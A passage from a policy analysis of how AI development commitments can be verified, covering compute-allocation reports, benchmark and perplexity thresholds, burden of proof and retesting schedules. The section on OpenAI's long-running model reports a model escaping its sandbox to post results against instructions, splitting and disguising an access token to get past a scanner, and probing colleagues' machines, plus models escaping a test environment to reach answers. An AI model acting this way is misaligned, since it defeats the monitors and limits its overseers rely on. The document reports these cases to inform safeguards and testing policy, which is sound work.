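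If competitors use the figures to slow down together, they may also face legal challenges under competition law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such arrangements as agreements between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The firm recommends working with the government and possibly seeking a legal exemption. A developer that publishes its own figures without agreeing to any limit seems to face less legal risk.

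Customer privacy is easier to protect, because an auditor can usually work out the total compute used for customers from account records and chip-hours, without reading their conversations. But the auditor also has to check that a supposed customer isn't part of the developer's research operation. Checking whether customer data was used in training is harder, especially if the developer has promised not to keep the data. Cankaya's system would keep confidential data inside the data centre, but it isn't ready.

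A figure such as 64% looks more certain than the work behind it justifies. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown that gave developers a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even in that case. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a reported 4% for non-capability research could be anything from nothing to 10%. An auditor could distinguish a developer at 40% from one at 20%, but couldn't verify a 5% floor. Regulators should therefore set limits far enough apart for the difference to be measurable.

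Precise figures can also draw attention away from what people care about most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might require approval of a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe. It analyses limits on training compute as a compromise, because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough to specify such a rule.

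### Which plans to slow AI need these disclosures

Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs verified disclosures of how developers allocate their compute, because a developer could break almost any rule by using chips that nobody is monitoring. Dean and Larsen's plan is the clearest case, since nobody could enforce its 15% cap on capability compute without knowing how developers divide their compute. They roughly estimate that the cap, if imposed from January 2027, would delay by about a year an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research.

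The Institute for Progress provides more independent support. It proposes moving resources once research crosses a risk threshold, and a government would need figures from before and after to know whether they had moved. Fist and colleagues also want the US to speed up work on verification technology now so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements later.

Checking other rules requires some parts of the system but not the published compute shares. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research, an auditor needs a complete log of which model each job used and for what, but doesn't need to know how much of the company's compute went to safety research. Amodei's plan, as Holland & Knight describe it, starts with evaluators embedded inside each company. They could notice dangerous practices without any published figures, but would need a full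 list of the company's chips to be confident they had seen everything.

Some slowdowns don't need an allocation report. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* predicts that governments will increasingly stop companies from releasing models until they are safe, and that this will slow AI without a coordinated plan. A regulator can see whether a model is on sale without inspecting the developer's chips. The American rule on rented chips could slow Chinese developers by limiting how much compute they get, whatever they use it for. Lifland objects that delaying training runs while research continues lets unused improvements build up, which could cause a sudden jump later. This objection is a reason to prefer a limit on research, but it doesn't show that every other limit needs allocation reports.

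The claim is therefore too broad, although most rules about what developers do internally do seem to require a complete job log. For some of those rules, accurate shares of compute would not be enough. Cankaya argues that overall proportions can't reveal whether a developer secretly ran an unapproved model, and wants evidence that identifies each piece of work. For example, a developer could correctly report 64% for capability research whether or not that research included a forbidden training run.

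## Capability thresholds and the tests that measure them

A complete job log would show an auditor which model did each piece of work, but not how capable that model is, and many commitments depend on capability. A developer might promise that its safeguards will score at least 90 on some test, or that it won't use any model scoring above 150 for AI research. Neither promise has a definite meaning until someone settles how to run the test.

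### The conditions of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* says a score depends on the model, its settings, the marking and the harness, which is the code that gives the model its tasks and tools. It predicts that small changes to these would probably reorder the top five models on most benchmarks.

A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets and how they are counted. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task on one try in five, so it scores 20% when only the first answer counts. If a task counts as solved when any of ten independent attempts succeeds, it scores 89%, and if all ten must succeed, it scores almost zero. Someone trying to build a weapon can keep trying, at least if they can tell a good answer from a bad one, so a test of whether a model stays below a maximum level of dangerous capability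 should count any success. A minimum standard for safeguards should require them to hold every time, because a filter that stops 99% of harmful requests has only a 90% chance of stopping ten in a row.

The other conditions also depend on whether the commitment is a ceiling or a floor.

| Condition | Ceiling on a dangerous ability | Floor for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers examine | The model with its filters off | The exact system that customers use |
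| Tools | Any that a skilled user could add | Those that customers have |
| Computing effort per question | Enough that more would barely raise the score | Every setting that customers can choose |
| Attempts | Any success counts | The safeguards must hold every time |
| Testers' effort | Weeks of bringing out the ability, including by fine-tuning | Weeks of trying to get past the safeguards |

A limit on computing effort also needs a unit. A limit of $10 per question reflects what a user might spend, but the amount of computing it buys changes with prices, so the same model could score differently a year later. A limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, keeps scores comparable but may fall behind the number of tokens people use in practice.

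The testers' access matters as much as their diligence. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about an earlier Anthropic model, inferred that the UK's AI Security Institute had only shallow access when it tested the model. If so, users with more time and later techniques might bring out dangerous abilities that the testers couldn't. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. A low score from testers who couldn't adjust the filters is weak evidence that a model is below a capability threshold.

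### Benchmarks wear out

Even a carefully specified test may be useful for only a year or so. When Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The tier can still show that a model has passed 50%, but not how far past it the model has gone.

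Other benchmarks become less useful because of faults in their questions. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI stopped treating it as a useful measure in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, so its score could exceed a capability ceiling that the model hasn't actually reached, while faulty marking makes it look less capable and could hide a real breach.

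A test can also lose precision before models reach the top of it. METR estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human programmer. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval was wide because METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and this model solved some of the hardest ones. Under a ceiling of 24 hours, the model would appear to be well within the limit, but the upper end of the interval is almost three times that limit.

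### Linking old tests to new ones

An index that combines many benchmarks lasts longer, because its makers can add hard tests as models outgrow the easy ones. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares it to chess ratings. Each model gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty and another for its slope, which reflects how quickly scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve connects these numbers to the scores. In its standard form, the curve is:

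expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The table applies the formula to two invented tests, each with a slope of 0.1.

| Model's capability | Old test, difficulty 120 | New test, difficulty 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 5% |
| 140 | 88% | 27% |
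| 160 | 98% | 73% |

Nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results. Because some models have taken both tests, the results can be used to compare a 2023 model that took only the old test with a 2026 model that took only the new one. The table also shows why the new test is necessary. As capability increases from 140 to 160, the score rises by 10 percentage points on the old test and by 46 on the new one.

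Differences in index scores can also be roughly converted into time. The best ECI score has risen by about 15 points per year since April 2024, compared with about 8 points per year before then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. At the newer rate, a 5-point difference equals about four months of progress at the frontier.

The main weakness of basing a commitment on an index of general capability is that one number stands for every ability. A model could be average at most things but exceptional at virology and still score below an overall ceiling. Such an index therefore suits limits on AI research better than limits on help with weapons.

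The index can also estimate a model's score when some results are missing. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Anthropic's own version, which combines internal and external tests. This flexibility helps researchers, but a developer that must keep its model's score below a ceiling could leave out the tests on which the model does best. Because all the scores are estimated together, adding new results can also change old scores, so an unchanged model might go from 149 to 151. A commitment should therefore list the required tests and specify the version of the index.

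### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures a model at an earlier stage. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. To measure how well it does so, researchers give it text that it hasn't seen. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the calculation uses only the probability it gave to the token that came next:

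log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Its log-perplexity, which researchers also call the pretraining loss, is 1.15. Its perplexity is 3.2, which means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. A better model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, for a log-perplexity of 0.80 and a perplexity of 2.2. Because lower perplexity is better, a limit on capability is a minimum for perplexity.

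Two developers can compare perplexity figures only if they use the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way, as Mint's *What is perplexity metric* notes. Suppose two models each assign a passage a total log-probability of −200. If the first model's developer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the second's into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, even though both models predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this discrepancy, but the developers would still have to choose a text that is equally unfamiliar to both models.

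### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and warns that nobody may be testing for them yet.

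The best argument for measuring perplexity is that a benchmark covers only abilities someone has thought to test, while a fall in perplexity might give warning of others. Pachocki also thinks AI could produce a sudden run of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than methods for monitoring models can improve. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor models. One such milestone would be finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

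On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of "model IQ" and wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

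OpenAI's proposal still lacks most of the terms it would need as a commitment. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would follow a breach. Outsiders can't check the published figures, because OpenAI measured them on its own internal code. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

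Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

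Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. He compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
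|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that barred models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

OpenAI's longer record supports the same conclusion. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period. The figures then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.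 Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible because OpenAI used little test data.

Kaplan also warns that developers would find ways around a limit on loss. A developer might end pretraining early and continue much the same learning under another name. Pachocki himself concedes that algorithmic progress can blur the line between training phases. A limit would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model with badly designed rewards can learn to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers intended. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

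A cap on pretraining might keep developers from using better-behaved models. In Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested makes this trend hard to interpret.

These objections rule out loss as the only limit, but Pachocki hadn't proposed that. He had acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from reasoning and is hard to compare across companies. He also expects a given fall in perplexity to mean more as models approach the unknown point where text can't be predicted any better, so equally spaced limits would allow increasingly large jumps in ability. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much to rely on perplexity. It seems more useful as an early warning, with a sharp fall leading to deeper testing, than as a legal limit.

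Kaplan recommends a combination of safeguards instead of a single loss threshold: capability tests after all training, embedded evaluators, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a delay before a frontier model helps build its successor. He would also track how much AI speeds up AI research. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic in October 2026, with extensive access. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so this measure, like loss, isn't yet precise enough for a threshold.

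A capability threshold that applied only at release would not cover a developer's internal models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that charts Anthropic disclosed include three such models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is considerably more capable than the company's best released model.

Training compute now looks like a weaker proxy for capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which puts them below SB 53's threshold for frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

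### A limit on age instead of ability

AI Futures Project proposes a rule that limits the use of new models without scoring their capabilities. A developer would have to wait nine months after a model finished training before using it to conduct or assist AI research. A model that finished training on 1 January 2027 could start this work on 1 October. In the meantime, the developer could sell it to customers, so the public would see what it can do before it helped build its successor.

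To apply the rule, an auditor needs a date and a record of what each model did. Nobody has to agree on a benchmark, and a developer gains nothing by having its model underperform on a test. The delay also postpones when a model could sabotage AI research or train the next model to share its aims.

The age rule automatically becomes stricter when progress speeds up. At 15 index points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 11 points behind the newest one, and at 30 points a year it is more than 22 behind. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development may accept the rule, since they would expect it to impose little burden. The group's modelling suggests that, compared with its minimum compute shares, the age rule allows faster progress while models are relatively weak and slower progress once they are stronger. Shorter delays restrict much less. At 15 points a year, the 60 to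 90 days that Amodei recommends amount to about 2.5 to 3.7 points, and Anthropic's present 14 days amount to about 0.6, which is less than most capability tests can detect.

But the rule doesn't limit how capable a new model may be, or stop the developer from releasing one that could help make a weapon. Human researchers can keep improving algorithms, and an old model can do more research if given better tools or more compute. After nine months, the developer may use the new model for research whether or not anyone has learned to control it, whereas OpenAI's proposed limits would stay in place until developers reached a safety milestone.

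A model's age can also be unclear. If a developer fine-tunes a two-year-old model on a new model's outputs, the result may have much of the new model's ability. Age should therefore be counted from the last change to the weights, and the register of models should record that date. The commitment also has to specify whether a new model may generate training data for its successor, since generating that data is a way of helping to build the successor.

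An auditor must decide which activities count as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice. It also mentions a more complicated alternative, which is to cap the index score of models used for AI research. Either way, the commitment needs a separate capability threshold for dangers from customers' use of the models.

### How close to the limit a score may come

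Suppose a developer has promised to keep a model below 150 on an index, and the model scores 148 with a standard error of 2. The standard error is the typical gap between the measured score and the true one, which arises because the test includes only some of the possible questions. The score is one standard error below the limit, so if the errors are normally distributed and nobody has other information about the model, there is about a 16% chance that its true score is above 150.

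Whether that is good enough depends on who has to prove what. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that the model is below the ceiling, the highest score it can report is:

150 − 1.645 × 2 = 146.7

If an accuser must instead show with 95% confidence that the model is above the ceiling, the score has to reach 153.3 before anyone can declare a breach. Between 146.7 and 153.3, neither the developer nor the accuser can prove its case. That gap equals about five months of progress at the recent pace, so a commitment that does not say who bears the burden of proof leaves much of its meaning undefined. Where a breach could be catastrophic, the developer should have to prove compliance.

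If a commitment sets a floor rather than a ceiling, the developer has to score above the line by a margin. Suppose its filters must stop at least 99% of harmful requests, and testers send 1,000 independent ones. Ten failures would match the floor exactly. The developer can have at most 4 failures to show with 95% confidence that the filters meet the floor, and an accuser needs at least 16 to show with the same confidence that they don't. If 8 requests get through, the developer can truthfully report a score of 99.2%, but it hasn't shown with 95% confidence that it is keeping its commitment.

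Putting the burden on the developer gives it a reason to pay for better tests. Using four times as many independent questions would cut the standard error from 2 to 1 and raise the highest acceptable score to 148.4, so the model that scored 148 would pass. But the commitment must fix the number of runs in advance, or a developer could repeat the test until the model passed by chance.

Adding questions to a test doesn't correct for testers who fail to bring out the model's full ability. If skilled users can later get 4 more points out of the same model, its real score is about 152, however small the standard error. A report should describe the testers' effort separately and, for a ceiling, add a margin for what they may have missed.

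The error in a capability score may not be symmetrical. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The interval extends 4.4 points above the score but only 2.5 below it. For a ceiling, an auditor should use the published upper end rather than assume equal error on both sides.

### Replacing a test without moving the threshold

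A commitment meant to last for years will probably still be in force after the test it names has been replaced. Testers can convert the threshold by running the old and new tests on the same models for a time and working out which scores correspond. In the earlier table's example, a score of 80% on the old test corresponds to a capability of about 134, which corresponds to a score of about 17% on the new test. A developer that had promised to stay below 80% on the old test would now have to stay below 17% on the new one.

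Converting the threshold to a score of 17% on the new test is legitimate but imprecise, because 17% of 50 questions is only eight or nine correct answers. If the new test had a difficulty of 130, the same threshold would be about 60%, and a small change in ability would visibly change the score. The best time to choose a replacement test is therefore while models near the threshold still score in the middle range on both tests.

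The conversion adds uncertainty. If the new test has a standard error of 2 and the conversion has an independent standard error of 1.5, the combined standard error is 2.5. This lowers the highest acceptable score under the ceiling of 150 from 146.7 to 145.9.

Memorised answers can also distort the conversion. Suppose the models used to link the tests score about 10% on the new test and 80% on the old one, but would have scored only 70% on the old one if they hadn't seen some of its questions. Matching 80% to 10% would make a ceiling too strict and a floor too lenient.

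Private questions reduce the risk that a model has memorised the answers, and AI Futures Project recommends including some in any government measure of capability. They may not stay private, because a developer that runs the test on its own computers could record them. The organisation in charge of the test could keep some questions in reserve, unused on any model, until it replaces the current ones. A model that does much better on the public questions than on equally hard reserve questions has probably memorised some answers.

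Somebody also has to decide when a test is no longer useful and which score on its replacement is equivalent. OpenAI accepts that interpreting shared standards will require some judgement, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The developer shouldn't make that judgement alone, because a favourable conversion between scores could make a breach count as compliance. The commitment should name the body that decides, give it a deadline and require it to publish the paired scores.

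It should also specify what applies until the decision. The old threshold could stay in force, and any model too capable for the old test to measure could count as above the ceiling. Otherwise a developer could wait for a test to saturate and then argue that no limit applied.

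## When a test result stops applying to a changed model

A score of 148 under a ceiling of 150 describes one version of a model, with the tools and settings it had on the day of the test. A month later, the developer may have retrained the model, connected it to new software or let it work for days instead of minutes. The commitment still applies, but the score may no longer be good evidence that the developer is meeting it.

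Test results can be a poor guide to how a model will behave in use, even when nobody has changed the model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary for more reasons as testers move from a model to a whole system, then to several systems working together.

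### Changes that leave the weights alone

| Change since the test | New weights? | How the old result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Yes | The model may have gained abilities or become less likely to refuse |
| New tools, such as web access | No | It can now carry out steps that it could only describe |
| Longer running time, or more computing per answer | No | It gets more attempts and more chances to go wrong |
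| Altered filters or instructions | No | The safeguards in the test may be gone |
| A new group of users | No | They may have skills or aims that the testers didn't imitate |
| Better ways of drawing out ability | Only if users fine-tune it | The model could do more than the test showed all along |

A commitment that requires new tests only for new weights would miss most of these changes. In July 2025, somebody made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI's chatbot receives before each conversation. Grok then made frequent antisemitic comments, as Chan recounts in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*.

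A result showing that a model can't do something becomes outdated much more easily than one showing that it can, because new tools may well add a missing ability but won't undo a demonstrated one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. A commitment could let low scores expire, while keeping the duties that follow from a high score in force until the developer shows that they are no longer needed.

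### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and let some staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the model then behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not detected.

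In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, but after an hour it found a weakness and posted its work. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it.

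In another case the model tried to get other systems' private solutions from the servers running an evaluation. A scanner stopped it after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

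OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. Because the model had been losing its instructions during long tasks, OpenAI trained it to retain them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. Finally, it made these sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model had, without good reason, explored its user's other machines and tried to enter some belonging to other employees. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

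The replay is limited evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI built them in response to these failures, so catching the same failures again doesn't show much about how well the safeguards would catch a new kind. The company doesn't give the number of replays or the share of misbehaviour that the safeguards caught. It also notes that the model didn't necessarily attempt the same action the second time.

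A short test can miss such behaviour simply because it has fewer steps in which the behaviour could occur. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying something forbidden at each step. A 20-step test has about a 2% chance of revealing this, but the chance of at least one attempt over 2,000 steps is 86%. In OpenAI's case the model was also more persistent than its predecessors, so a sandbox that had been good enough for them was no longer sufficient.

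OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, and that developers should begin with limited, monitored use that they can stop. That seems right, but starting this way works only if early mistakes do little harm. OpenAI could pause the model, but the other contestants had already seen what it posted.

Testing can itself cause harm. A day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, and a more capable unreleased model, had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of hacking skills. They broke into a database containing the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. A commitment to test more often therefore has to cover how the developer contains the model during testing.

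OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has since tied safety reviews to access. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to practical use by staff, and another before outsiders can use it. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and reach at that stage.

Old tests can also become less convincing as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that a simulated situation that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. If both generations pass the same test, the newer one's pass may be weaker evidence. The test can still be useful. In an OpenAI study, models behaved differently in tests than in real use, but those that scored better in the tests tended to behave better in real use.

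### Five reasons to test again

Testing at every release is the simplest rule, because nobody has to judge whether a change is important. But it misses whatever happens between releases, such as users finding a new jailbreak, and it gives the developer a reason to avoid calling an update a release.

Testing *after a set time* catches slow changes in how people use a model and how well they can draw out its abilities, but the interval has to be short. If a developer's models improve as fast as the frontier recently has, about 15 index points a year, a six-month-old result could come from a system 7.5 points less capable than the current one.

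A limit on extra training is easy to check from a job log. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case that expires once further training exceeds 10% of the compute used for the original pretraining. The limit must apply to the total across updates. If each monthly update uses 1%, no single update reaches 10%, but the eleventh takes the total past it. The safety case also expires when better prompting and tools have improved the model by more than would be expected in one year. This second limit covers changes that leave the weights alone, but it is much harder to measure.

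A rule based on *substantial modification* can cover any kind of change, but it depends on who decides what is substantial. A rule based on *incidents* responds to real behaviour, but only after something has gone wrong. It is best to test again as soon as any one of these triggers occurs, since each covers changes that the others miss.

### The rules in late 2026

California and the EU both have rules on when developers must reassess a model. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) is binding. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is one optional way to meet the requirements of the AI Act, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing on 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). OpenAI's governance framework covers both sets of rules.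 Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) is voluntary and separate from the company's SB 53 framework.

| Rule | What leads to a new assessment or report | Regular interval | Similar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Deploying a new or "substantially modified" model | None for deployed models | No special rule |
| EU Code | A material change in ability, tools, computing per answer or use; a serious incident or near miss; better test methods | Six months, for a developer's most capable models on the market | Fewer duties |
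| OpenAI | Strong reason to doubt that the risks are still acceptable, for example after further training or a serious incident | A decision every six months on whether to update the report | Uses the EU exemption |
| Anthropic | Releasing a significantly more capable model, or finding that an internal one poses significantly greater risks | A risk report every three to six months | May analyse them together |

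SB 53 gives developers the most discretion. They set their own criteria for when a model has been "substantially modified", and they don't have to count new tools or a longer running time as substantial modifications. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state, usually within 15 days, but the law doesn't require a new test afterward.

The EU Code is much more specific. It requires a developer to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its argument that a model is safe enough would no longer hold. If a deliberate change undermines that argument, the developer must finish a full assessment before putting the changed model on the market, though it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. Between full assessments, it must run lighter tests at points it sets in advance, based, for example, on time, training compute or user access.

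OpenAI's framework weakens some of the Code's wording. The Code requires the lighter tests throughout a model's life, while OpenAI "may from time to time" run them. The Code waives the six-monthly update if a model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, whereas OpenAI waives it if the capabilities haven't *materially* changed. A developer that makes a small improvement every month could disagree with a regulator about whether the changes are material.

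Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already publicly analysed. The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, not when its staff start using the model, so an auditor would need both dates.

The Code's allowance for similar models can save a developer a lot of work, including the outside evaluation. To qualify, a model must score no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant lightweight benchmarks, except by a negligible margin or through minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different route to harm or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

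A reference model must have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. This helps stop small changes from adding up. If every monthly version could serve as the reference for the next, a model that gained one index point a month could gain 12 points in a year without a full assessment. The exception for older models is more lenient, but few new frontier models will score as low as one from before July 2025. A bigger weakness is that a developer whose reference model turns out to be unsafe has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

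These rules have changed often. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in December 2025 that nine of twelve company policies addressed how often to evaluate models. It covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* reports that former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler criticised OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI was looking to change the framework again in August 2026.

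### A schedule for twelve systems

Suppose a developer updates each of its twelve systems monthly, making 144 updates a year. It could run a full test on every update. Or it could run a short screening test on every update and a full test only every six months, after any change on an agreed list (such as adding new tools), and when a screening test indicates a possible problem.

Assume that a full test takes five people 20 business days, or 100 person-days, that a screening test takes one person-day, and that each tester works 220 days a year. The EU Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

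Assume also that ten of the 144 updates would break the developer's commitment. A full test catches 90% of these, while the screening flags half of them and 5% of harmless updates. Twelve updates a year include a change on the list, and four of those twelve would break the commitment.

| | Full test every time | Triggers plus screening |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests a year | 144 | 45 |
| Screening tests a year | 0 | 144 |
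| Person-days | 14,400 | 4,644 |
| Testers needed | 65 | 21 |
| Bad updates caught before release | 9 of 10 | about 6 of 10 |

Of the 45 full tests, 24 are on the six-monthly schedule, 12 are for listed changes and 9 follow alarms, about 6 of which are false. Four of the bad updates go straight to a full test, and the screening flags three more. Full tests before release catch about six of these seven. The other three bad updates go into service without a full test, and the developer's next chance to catch them is the next scheduled test, about three months later on average.

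The second plan costs about a third as much but lets roughly four bad updates through instead of one. The first plan is also hard to carry out on time. A month has about 21 business days, so a developer that waited for each full test would release every update about a month late. A developer that released before testing would finish each test just as the next version replaced the tested one.

Neither plan finds a failure that its tests don't cover, such as misbehaviour that appears only after the model has worked for days. Testing every update also misses what happens between updates, such as a new jailbreak or an incident, which the second plan can include in its list of triggers. But the second plan depends heavily on the screening. If the screening flagged only one of the six unlisted bad updates instead of three, five would go into service unflagged. The developer should therefore try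 the screening on old versions that have already failed a full test.

The screening must also compare each version with the last fully tested version, not with the previous month's. Suppose an alarm goes off when a score rises by more than two points, and a system gains one point a month. Comparing each version with the previous month's would never set off the alarm, but comparing it with the last fully tested version would do so in the third month.

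For most systems, triggers plus screening seem to be the better use of testers. Systems close to a dangerous threshold should still get a full test before every update. If two of the twelve systems were that close, this would add at most 20 full tests a year, which would require about nine more testers.

### Checking that customers get the tested model

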